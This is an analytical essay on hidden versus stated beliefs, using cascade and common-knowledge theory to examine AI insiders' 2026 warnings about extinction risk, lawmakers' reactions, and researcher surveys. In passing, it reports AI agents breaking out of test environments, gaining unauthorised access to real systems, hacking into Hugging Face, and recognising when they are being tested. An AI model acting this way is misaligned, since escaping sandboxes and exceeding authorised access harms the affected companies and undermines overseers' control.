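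Hardly anyone foresaw East Germany's 1989 revolution, including those who took part. Kuran cites a poll taken a few months later in which 76% of East Germans said the events had taken them completely by surprise. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins in. Thresholds are hard to observe because people living under a dictatorship have good reason to hide them from the police and pollsters. They may not even know their own threshold until they see a crowd protesting.

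Evidence collected after a government falls can mislead in the opposite direction, because people who were content with it gain from saying they always hated it. Historians will then find more hidden opposition than there was. Kuran's theory is also difficult to refute, because thresholds can be inferred afterwards to fit whatever happened. A skeptic could say that the Soviet change of policy explains most of 1989 by itself, because it made protest safer for everyone at once. The growth of the Leipzig marches from week to week fits Kuran's account better, but it doesn't measure anyone's private opinion.

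The same caution applies to any sudden wave of statements. The public warnings about AI in September 2026, for example, may have been a cascade or a common response to the same news. People who speak up in a cascade aren't necessarily sincere, either. The person with threshold 99 speaks only when silence has become conspicuous, and might privately disagree with the other 99.

### When everyone knows that everyone knows

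People in Granovetter's square can count who has already acted, but researchers who each decide privately whether to sign something can't, so their expectations of each other become important. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. When Betty emailed Fred and Barney separately, both men learned the same fact, but it did not become common knowledge.

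The political scientist Michael Chwe describes an everyday case in *Rational Ritual* (2001). Two co-workers are at opposite ends of a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to have a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If one of them heard the shout but isn't sure that the other did, staying on the bus is safer. Staying on is also safer for someone who knows that the other heard but doubts that the other knows this. If they catch each other's eye as the friend shouts, neither has these doubts.

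Chwe argued that public ceremonies help people learn what others know. At a coronation, people see the new king and also see everyone else seeing him. He found some support for this in television advertising. A new kind of computer is more useful if other people buy it too, so its maker benefits when viewers know that millions of others are watching the same advertisement. Makers of such products were more willing than other advertisers to pay extra per viewer for the most popular programmes. This evidence is indirect, because popular programmes may attract these companies for other reasons.

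A public statement can change what people do even when it tells them nothing new, as an old logic puzzle shows. Ann and Ben both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so each knows that at least one of them is muddy. Their father says aloud, "At least one of you is muddy," and then asks them twice whether they can tell if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time and yes the second.

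The father's statement let Ann work out what Ben had seen. Before it, she thought her own forehead might be clean, in which case Ben would see no mud and wouldn't know that anyone was muddy. After it, she knew that if Ben had seen a clean forehead, he would have realised at once that the mud was on his own. He said no the first time, so he must have seen mud on hers. Ben reasoned the same way. If the father had whispered the same sentence to each child separately, neither could have worked out that their own forehead was muddy.

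The psychologist Steven Pinker's book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025) is about common knowledge. When the boy says that the emperor has no clothes, he tells the crowd only what they can already see, but everybody now knows that everybody else has heard it, so laughing becomes safe. Pinker and colleagues also tested common knowledge with a game in which a butcher and a baker could each earn a safe amount by working alone, or a larger amount by working together if both chose to. Players chose to work together far more often when a loudspeaker had announced the opportunity than when messengers had told each of them separately, even if the players told by messenger knew that their partner had been told too. The game rewarded both players for acting together, but a researcher who speaks up may have colleagues who would rather punish the speaker than join in.

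Pinker also explains why people sometimes avoid common knowledge. Two colleagues who each suspect that the other thinks their project is dangerous can keep working together comfortably. Once one of them says so aloud, both have to decide what to do about it.

A statement can reach millions of people without creating common knowledge of what their peers think. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that high-profile warnings of extinction had increased public interest in regulating AI. An open letter signed by scientists makes it common knowledge that those scientists are worried, but readers don't learn from it what their neighbours think, and legislators don't learn how their colleagues would vote. A letter that attracts few signatures may do harm by publicly showing that most people didn't sign, so some campaigns keep names secret until enough people have joined.

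### Correcting the mistake

If people stay quiet because they misjudge each other's views, telling them what others think should help. In an experiment published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with 500 married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In private, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed. The economists told half the men the true figure for their session. All the men could then sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and 32% of the informed men did so, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The study didn't find a clear increase in the number who had such jobs.

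Attempts to reduce students' drinking by correcting these misjudgments have had mixed results. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance*, assigned new students at Princeton to group discussions about either how students misjudge each other's comfort with alcohol or how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, students from the first kind of discussion reported drinking less. Many American colleges then tried to get the same effect with posters and advertisements. Wechsler and colleagues (2003) compared colleges that ran these campaigns with colleges that didn't, and found no reduction in drinking. Students can ignore or disbelieve a poster more easily than they can classmates who spend an hour admitting to the same discomfort.

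Correcting people's beliefs about how many others accept climate change has mostly had disappointing results. Geiger and colleagues showed half of their participants the true share of people in their country who believed in human-caused climate change. Among believers, this had no detectable effect on willingness to change their own lifestyle or on support for government action. Their willingness to express their opinion to strangers rose by an estimated 0.05 standard deviations, a tiny increase with an uncertainty range that included zero.

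The participants had taken some notice of the information. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, believers who saw the true figure of 88% estimated the share of believers at 73% on average, while those who didn't see it estimated 64%. But a more accurate estimate gave them little reason to fly less or eat less beef.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested eleven brief interventions in 63 countries, including one about pluralistic ignorance. None got people to do more of a tedious online task that funded real tree planting. Support for climate policies already averaged 72% across these countries, so there was less room to raise it. *The role of policy appraisals and second-order beliefs in public support* (2025), a British study, suggests that publicising the true level of support may help policies that are already popular, but that less popular ones need something more.

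Correcting people's misjudgments of each other seems to work best when they already want to do something but hold back because of what others might think. Many of the Saudi men apparently didn't object to their wives working, whereas someone who doesn't want to pay for climate policy won't change their mind on learning that the neighbours would pay. It may also matter whose views people are told about. Bursztyn and colleagues told the men about others in the same room, many of whom they knew, while Geiger and colleagues told people about strangers across the country. An AI laboratory could adapt the Saudi study's method by asking its staff for anonymous estimates of the risk and showing everyone the results at the same meeting. Like the alignment researchers who misjudged their colleagues' timelines, the staff might find that the others were less alarmed than they had thought.

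## AI company staff and lawmakers: from private worry to public warning

Outsiders seldom see anonymous surveys of an AI company's staff, so they have to infer insiders' views from what they say in public, whom they say it to, and what they might lose by saying it.

### Altman before the Senate

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At the time he ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. He risked little by writing this, because he had no AI company to protect and many of his readers worked in technology and liked big predictions. That December he co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

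On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee as OpenAI's chief executive. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, read the 2015 sentence aloud. He suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and said that the effect on jobs was his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered the part about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of AI companies who was testifying beside him, told the senators that he doubted employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman still hadn't said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

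Neither answer mentioned extinction. The second was vague enough to suit several audiences. *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) listed it among earlier warnings about extinction, but a senator worried about unemployment could equally have heard it as a remark about unemployment.

Altman may have stopped believing what he wrote in 2015, although in January 2023 he told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". A kinder explanation is that Blumenthal offered an easier topic and Altman took it. The hypothetical researcher who talks to a legislator about hacking also chooses an easier topic, but Blumenthal had Altman's blunt version in front of him and helped to soften it.

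### One sentence about extinction

Two weeks later, Altman signed a blunter warning. On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main rivals.

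The organisers wrote in an introduction that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. The format suited that aim because each signer appeared alongside well-known people and would not face follow-up questions.

So many people could agree on the sentence because it left out almost everything they might have disagreed about, including any probability, date or policy. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it honestly.

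A signature can also suggest more alarm than the signer feels. Two months earlier, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Many of the signers who later gave interviews hadn't expected a pause or argued for one, and existential risk wasn't their main concern. They thought companies were moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to that.

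### Leaving OpenAI, and speaking afterwards

Some insiders decided they had to quit before they could speak publicly about AI risk. Hinton left Google in May 2023 for this reason. However, leaving OpenAI didn't necessarily free former employees to speak.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had regretted her early Covid articles, reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance and forecasting, refused to sign and said at the time that he had given up about 85% of his family's net worth. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists him among the researchers who left over safety.

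Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the terms.

A contract like this silences people more reliably than ridicule does, because employees who sign it know the penalty in advance, while those who fear mockery have to guess how an audience will react. The agreement also made former employees' silence useless as evidence of what they thought, since those who considered OpenAI reckless would have said nothing critical, just like those who admired it. Outsiders couldn't even know that a contract was the reason for the silence.

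On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks ranging up to human extinction, and asked companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, to foster a culture that tolerates open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

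Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only named signer still at a leading AI company was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had no particular warning to give about his employers. We would expect this pattern if speaking out was risky, although we can't tell from 13 signatures how many colleagues agreed. Most former staff didn't sign, even though they were by then free of the old terms. They may have feared for their next job or simply not been worried about AI.

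### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, many more people signed a letter with a milder request. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter's website listed 1,293 names two days later, according to Notebookcheck, and the total came close to 1,400.

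The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, two of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. That made signing much safer for everyone below them. It may also have put some pressure on staff who weren't worried, since a missing name is easy to notice when the boss has signed. In 2024, no one working at OpenAI had signed by name. The long public list suggests that signing by name had become less risky, though the evidence is weaker if many of the entries are anonymous.

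The letter's signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) called the language "notably careful and slightly vague". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that the signers wanted mechanisms for a future slowdown and weren't asking companies to slow down yet.

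Mowshowitz also concluded that many of the signers were terrified. Some probably were, but the letter shows only that a large number of insiders wanted the option of slowing down, not how dangerous they thought AI was. The request didn't contain the word "extinction", and a person can want the option to slow down without expecting a disaster.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In seven posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities and can build its own successors.

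Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes a post in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If anything, he said, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and then express fear in private.

Within about a day, two senior employees still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced models, wrote that extinction or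 something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

Hubinger soon posted a clarification, quoted in Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'*, that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to this second post. Both posts were presumably sincere, but by citing only the second, Anthropic left a calmer impression than its own alignment lead had given. The CNN story, which Scripps News carried as *'Gambling with our lives'*, also reported Hubinger's figure as *under* 10%, the reverse of what he had plainly stated.

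The replies supported only part of what Coxon had said. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. Neither said that executives tone this down for journalists, and Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* noted that nobody could independently verify Coxon's account of private fear. Axios offered some outside support. Its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly spooked.

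Coxon's own thread also suggests that "the people building AI" don't all share the same worry. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. If he was right, many staff at one of the two companies had little fear to hide.

### What it cost to say

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity there would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also left the industry. In *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile in Hindustan Times, he rejected the label "whistleblower" because he hadn't revealed any company secrets. He said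 he had only repeated in public what researchers discuss among themselves.

His complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he expected that it would have to cut corners if the race continued.

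Hubinger and Marks did not make as visible a sacrifice as Coxon, and they also said less. Coxon had said that AI might kill everyone and accused his employers of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger endorsed the claim about AI but defended Anthropic's efforts. Evidently, someone could now keep a senior job at Anthropic while saying publicly that the technology might end humanity. It is less clear that Hubinger could have made the accusation as comfortably, since Coxon had resigned before making it.

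### The chief executives agree

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that investing in safety wasn't enough, and that progress in capabilities had to slow so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, with early signs of self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

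In *I Agree With Jacob*, the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) compared Coxon's and Amodei's texts and found that they agreed on the problem but not on what to do about it. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, and said that a private company shouldn't be launching this gamble at all. Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting model training, and proposed giving outside evaluators access to AI models comparable to what employees have.

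On the day the essay appeared, Altman said he agreed. He wrote that the question of pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks", and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Altman's remark is a small example of a gap between private and public talk, since OpenAI's leaders had been discussing a slowdown among themselves for weeks before he backed one publicly.

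Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. He called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. AI companies would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips in a slowdown, so Huang had a commercial reason to disagree, just as critics thought Amodei had one to warn of danger.

### Trump and his officials

On 10 September a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He worried that the United States might lose the AI race to China.

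Former officials told Sanger and Volz that people in the White House and elsewhere in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but didn't want to cross Trump (*As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). "There is a fear of getting ahead of the president," said Michael Garcia, who had left the government's cybersecurity agency in June. Garcia added that technology executives sometimes phoned the president to complain about a planned policy, and that these calls could end it.

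At a cybersecurity conference that same week, the White House's national cyber director talked about balancing innovation with security and did not directly address the new fears. He may have said what he thought, but a privately alarmed official would have had good reason to give the same speech.

### Members of Congress

Congress reacted faster than it had to any earlier warning from an AI company. Within three days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, called for action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said that Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously" (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI.

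Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, an idea that many opponents of California's SB 1047 had attacked as science fiction. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Party leaders showed less urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections.

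Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told a television audience that the situation was "scary stuff". Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that he also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. These positions are compatible, since a frightening warning can come from an organised campaign.

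The same article describes a more familiar gap between public and private statements. OpenAI and other companies have publicly welcomed oversight and sensible rules, but have sometimes privately warned against steps they consider too burdensome. The companies could fairly reply that favouring rules in general doesn't commit them to accepting any specific rule. Still, a legislator who heard only the public statements would underestimate the resistance from the companies' lobbyists.

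### A doubter who wanted anonymity

Not every Democrat was alarmed. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee, who would speak only anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong," referring to Coxon. The lawmaker added that people who come with extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

Both the opinion and the anonymity fit what earlier sections described. The remark about credibility shows that people could still lose credibility for sounding extreme, even in the week when the subject dominated discussion in Washington. An expert who kept a 20% estimate from this lawmaker for fear of losing credibility would have been right. Yet the lawmaker also saw some risk in doubting the warnings openly, perhaps because so many colleagues in the party had just called for urgent action, or because voters might remember the remark if something went wrong.

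One anonymous quotation is weak evidence. Politicians in Washington regularly ask for anonymity, often just to avoid a quarrel with a colleague. This lawmaker also made the unflattering admission that they supported a special committee on AI partly because it would save their own staff the trouble of learning about the subject.

Others, including Huang, Trump and several newspaper columnists, doubted the warnings under their own names and suffered no obvious harm. The risk of speaking openly seems to have depended on a person's associates, since a Democrat in Congress had reason to be discreet about doubt that week and a Trump appointee about worry.

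### A coordinated campaign?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Fox News that the warnings were a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting heavy regulation. There is some evidence of coordination. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, according to paddo, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own before seeking advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, who then amplified what he wrote.

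The AI researcher Nathan Lambert looked at the same facts in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) and concluded that this was "opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign. Arranging an interview before a big announcement is normal, and he thought nobody involved had expected so large a response. Lambert's view is useful because he rejects Coxon's main claim and considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing.

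Coordination would explain how a message spread, but it wouldn't affect whether the message was true or whether Coxon believed it. Nobody has produced evidence that Hubinger and Marks agreed beforehand to reply. Such an agreement would matter more, because it would make their statements weaker evidence that staff spontaneously felt free to speak.

A related suspicion is that fear is good for business. Anthropic was about to go public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing essays by technology executives, accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he objected that Anthropic was winning the race, so its chief executive was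 the wrong person to decide how fast everyone should go.

### What insiders know

A Washington Post editorial objected that people who work closely with AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become" and can't say how society will adapt. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* summarised the editorial and noted that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI company.

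Marcus, who in 2023 had pressed Altman to name his worst fear, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do anytime soon. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* also discusses his point that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields where they expect the catastrophe to begin. A researcher who is good at training models may know nothing about how hard it is to make and spread a pathogen.

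Lambert thought working at a leading AI company distorts judgment. In his experience, people at Anthropic and OpenAI operate with "a religious energy", and extreme forecasts become normal there. He expected AI to speed up AI research by less than insiders think, because human decisions and limited computing power would still slow the research. But he acknowledged that many researchers at these companies had predicted AI's progress better than he had.

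These objections are strong against Hubinger's 10% estimate. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so his estimate depends on arguments that outsiders can also examine, and years among worried colleagues could have raised it. The same doubt applies to Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned. They might be more concerned because they know more about unreleased models, or only because they have spent more years at the same company.

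The objections are much weaker against Coxon's other claims, which concern things that insiders know and outsiders don't, such as what colleagues say at lunch and how unreleased models behave. Coxon said that models now recognise when researchers are testing them and reason about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Someone can know that fact very well and still be a poor judge of what will follow from it.

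### What followed by December

Sanders and Casar introduced their ban in September, and it has not become law. By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and none had passed.

Trump's public position changed between September and November. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Listeners could find support for almost any policy in these statements, and it is hard to say which, if any, came closest to his private view.

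Amodei acted on part of his proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. People in senior positions also continued to speak bluntly. Paul Christiano had joined OpenAI's board in September, the same week as Coxon's posts. Forbes Australia reported that in November he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

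### Hidden views, changed views or old warnings

Mowshowitz called the September episode a preference cascade, and paddo thought that was the right term. That would mean people had been hiding their worry, and each one who spoke made it safer for the next, as in Granovetter's threshold model. Insiders may instead have become more worried after the summer's hacking incidents, or they may have been saying the same thing for years to a public that had finally started listening.

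Each explanation implies something different about what insiders thought and said in June 2026, before the incidents. If this was a cascade, they were already worried but kept quiet. If the incidents changed their minds, they were less worried then than afterward. If the warnings were old, they were already worried and had said so. The record of what they thought and said differs from person to person.

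| Person | Before the summer of 2026 | September 2026 | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Had put the risk as high as 20% and signed the 2023 call for a pause | Said "Dario is right" | Old warning |
| Dario Amodei | Had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Said he had recently become convinced that AI must slow down | Old warning about the danger, changed view about the pace |
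| Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI | Had not asked himself whether AI was moving too fast, by his own account | Asked himself this "for the first time" | Changed view |
| Jacob Coxon | Assumed that governments would slow AI down if it became necessary | Resigned and said that companies were gambling with people's lives | Changed view |
| The executives Coxon described | Feared AI in private and sounded sensible in the press, by his account | Not named | Hidden view |

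The incidents were serious enough to change minds. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to get into another company's systems. Before that summer, a sceptic could say that AI agents had never done this on such a scale.

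The order of events also suggests that the cascade, if there was one, began before Coxon's posts. Clark's remark, reported in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), came hours before them. Pachocki had warned a day or two earlier that AI's abilities were growing faster than researchers' ability to monitor them. More than a thousand employees had already signed the July letter.

People's own accounts of why they spoke deserve some suspicion. In the Twitter experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, people with an unpopular opinion were more willing to share it if they could imply that an article had persuaded them. The hacking incidents offered a similar excuse. An executive who had been frightened since 2023 could say in September that recent events had convinced him, without being asked why he had kept quiet until then. Amodei's earlier public statements make this less likely in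 his case, but an executive with no such record could either have changed his mind or have been worried all along.

Hubinger had been writing about the danger for years before September. In November 2025 he posted an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for his colleagues, on a forum that AI safety researchers read. His worry was widely shared inside Anthropic and known outside it. In September he put a number on it and used the words "kill all humans", on a site where people outside the field could see it. Nothing about the technology had changed between 7 and 9 September, and he was plainly responding to Coxon, but he was stating a known view more starkly to a wider audience rather than revealing a hidden one.

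It remains to be explained why Coxon's warning drew so much more attention than earlier ones. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, and reached about one million. Coxon's first post had 169 million by 13 September. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been trying to get such a message across for years "with little luck", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

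paddo's answer is that people who still worked at the companies backed Coxon up, whereas earlier resignations had met with silence. The contrast wasn't quite that sharp, because Altman had replied to Leike's posts in 2024 by agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. But Altman's reply didn't mention extinction, while Hubinger's turned one person's complaint into something closer to an admission. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed to the audience instead. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September polls found at least 71% of Americans opposed to having one built near them. People who were already angry about AI had a new reason to be. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* adds the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's solution of a famous problem in mathematics as possible reasons,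 and notes that researchers' fear of extinction had "never exactly been a secret".

The audience also heard the number differently from people who use such numbers every day. Axios observed that people inside an AI company may use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. To outsiders, it sounds like an airline's head of safety telling passengers that one flight in ten will crash.

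Lichtenberg also raised the less flattering possibility of an "availability cascade", a term Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have used for a claim that seems more and more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. People in an availability cascade acquire a new belief, whereas those in a preference cascade reveal one they already had. The claim may be true in either case, but if this was an availability cascade, 169 million views would be very weak evidence of how many people had already been worried.

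The explanation that old warnings finally got attention fits the public best, because Coxon's message was so similar to ones that had failed. Changed views explain more about the executives, who had talked about the danger before but now asked for a slowdown. The evidence for a cascade is strongest for staff below the executives. Some of them probably found it easier to speak bluntly after Hubinger did, but apart from Coxon's report there is little evidence of what they had been holding back.

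Lawmakers' private views are the hardest to infer from their public statements. Sanders was already working on a ban and Lieu had already sponsored a bill, so neither was revealing anything new. Lawmakers and aides told Sanger and Volz that many of the others had associated AI with complaints about data centres until that week. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Some may have been privately worried for longer, as Nate Soares has reported of officials he spoke to. Lambert suspected that others were joining a popular cause. The same call for action on Wednesday could have come from a member who had worried for years, one who had changed their mind on Tuesday night, or one who was reacting to the view count.

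## Testing whether stated views on AI risk match held views

An observer needs evidence of a speaker's beliefs beyond the public statement to show that the speaker is understating or overstating a risk. Surveys are the obvious source, because respondents have no audience to please and pollsters rarely publish answers with names attached.

### Asking for a probability or a worry

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% for a version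 limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for a version limited to cases where people fail to control advanced AI.

People should not rate the last outcome as more likely than the first, because it is only one way the first could happen. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a loss of control apparently raised the typical estimate.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) got a result that sounds very different when they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories, and only 3.4% were about existential risk. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

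Both results can be true, because people can take a danger seriously without worrying about it most. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still name fake videos, which already exist, as the bigger worry. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey answered similarly. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, the highest share for any scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

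Asking for a single worry also splits similar answers between categories. The UCL team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the five categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could belong to several. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, called the result a corrective to media hype but acknowledged that the 3% figure for existential risk didn't tell the full story.

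Karanam also reported that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and industry. If industry researchers secretly feared extinction much more than academics did, a confidential survey might have shown it. But the industry group covered far more than the few companies that build the most powerful systems.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because doing so treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that every policy is a bet on some guess about the future. She adds that the answers disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. A probability question is also better for finding hidden worry, since a researcher with a secret estimate of 20% could truthfully answer "misinformation" to the UCL question.

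### Who answers, and in what form

Most of the people each team invited didn't take part. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered payment and heard from 15%. The UCL team emailed 99,516 authors and offered no payment. About 7.6% of them started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% appear in the analysis. AI Impacts' 15% includes everyone who answered any question, so it is fairer to compare it with UCL's 7.6% than with the 4% that AI Impacts uses.

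Low response distorts a result only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. If 30% of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and these people were twice as likely as others to reply, they would make up about 46% of respondents (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7)). That is close to the 47% that Grace and colleagues found with their broadest question. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* doubted that the bias could be so large, because response rates differed between demographic groups by at most about 1.5 to 1. At that ratio, a true 30% would appear as 39%.

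AI Impacts' best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn people about AI. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

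Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers still suspected an alarmist bias, pointing to the framing of the questions and to funding from organisations that promote effective altruism. Funding could influence which questions a survey includes, but it doesn't explain why people who had hardly considered the subject said 5%.

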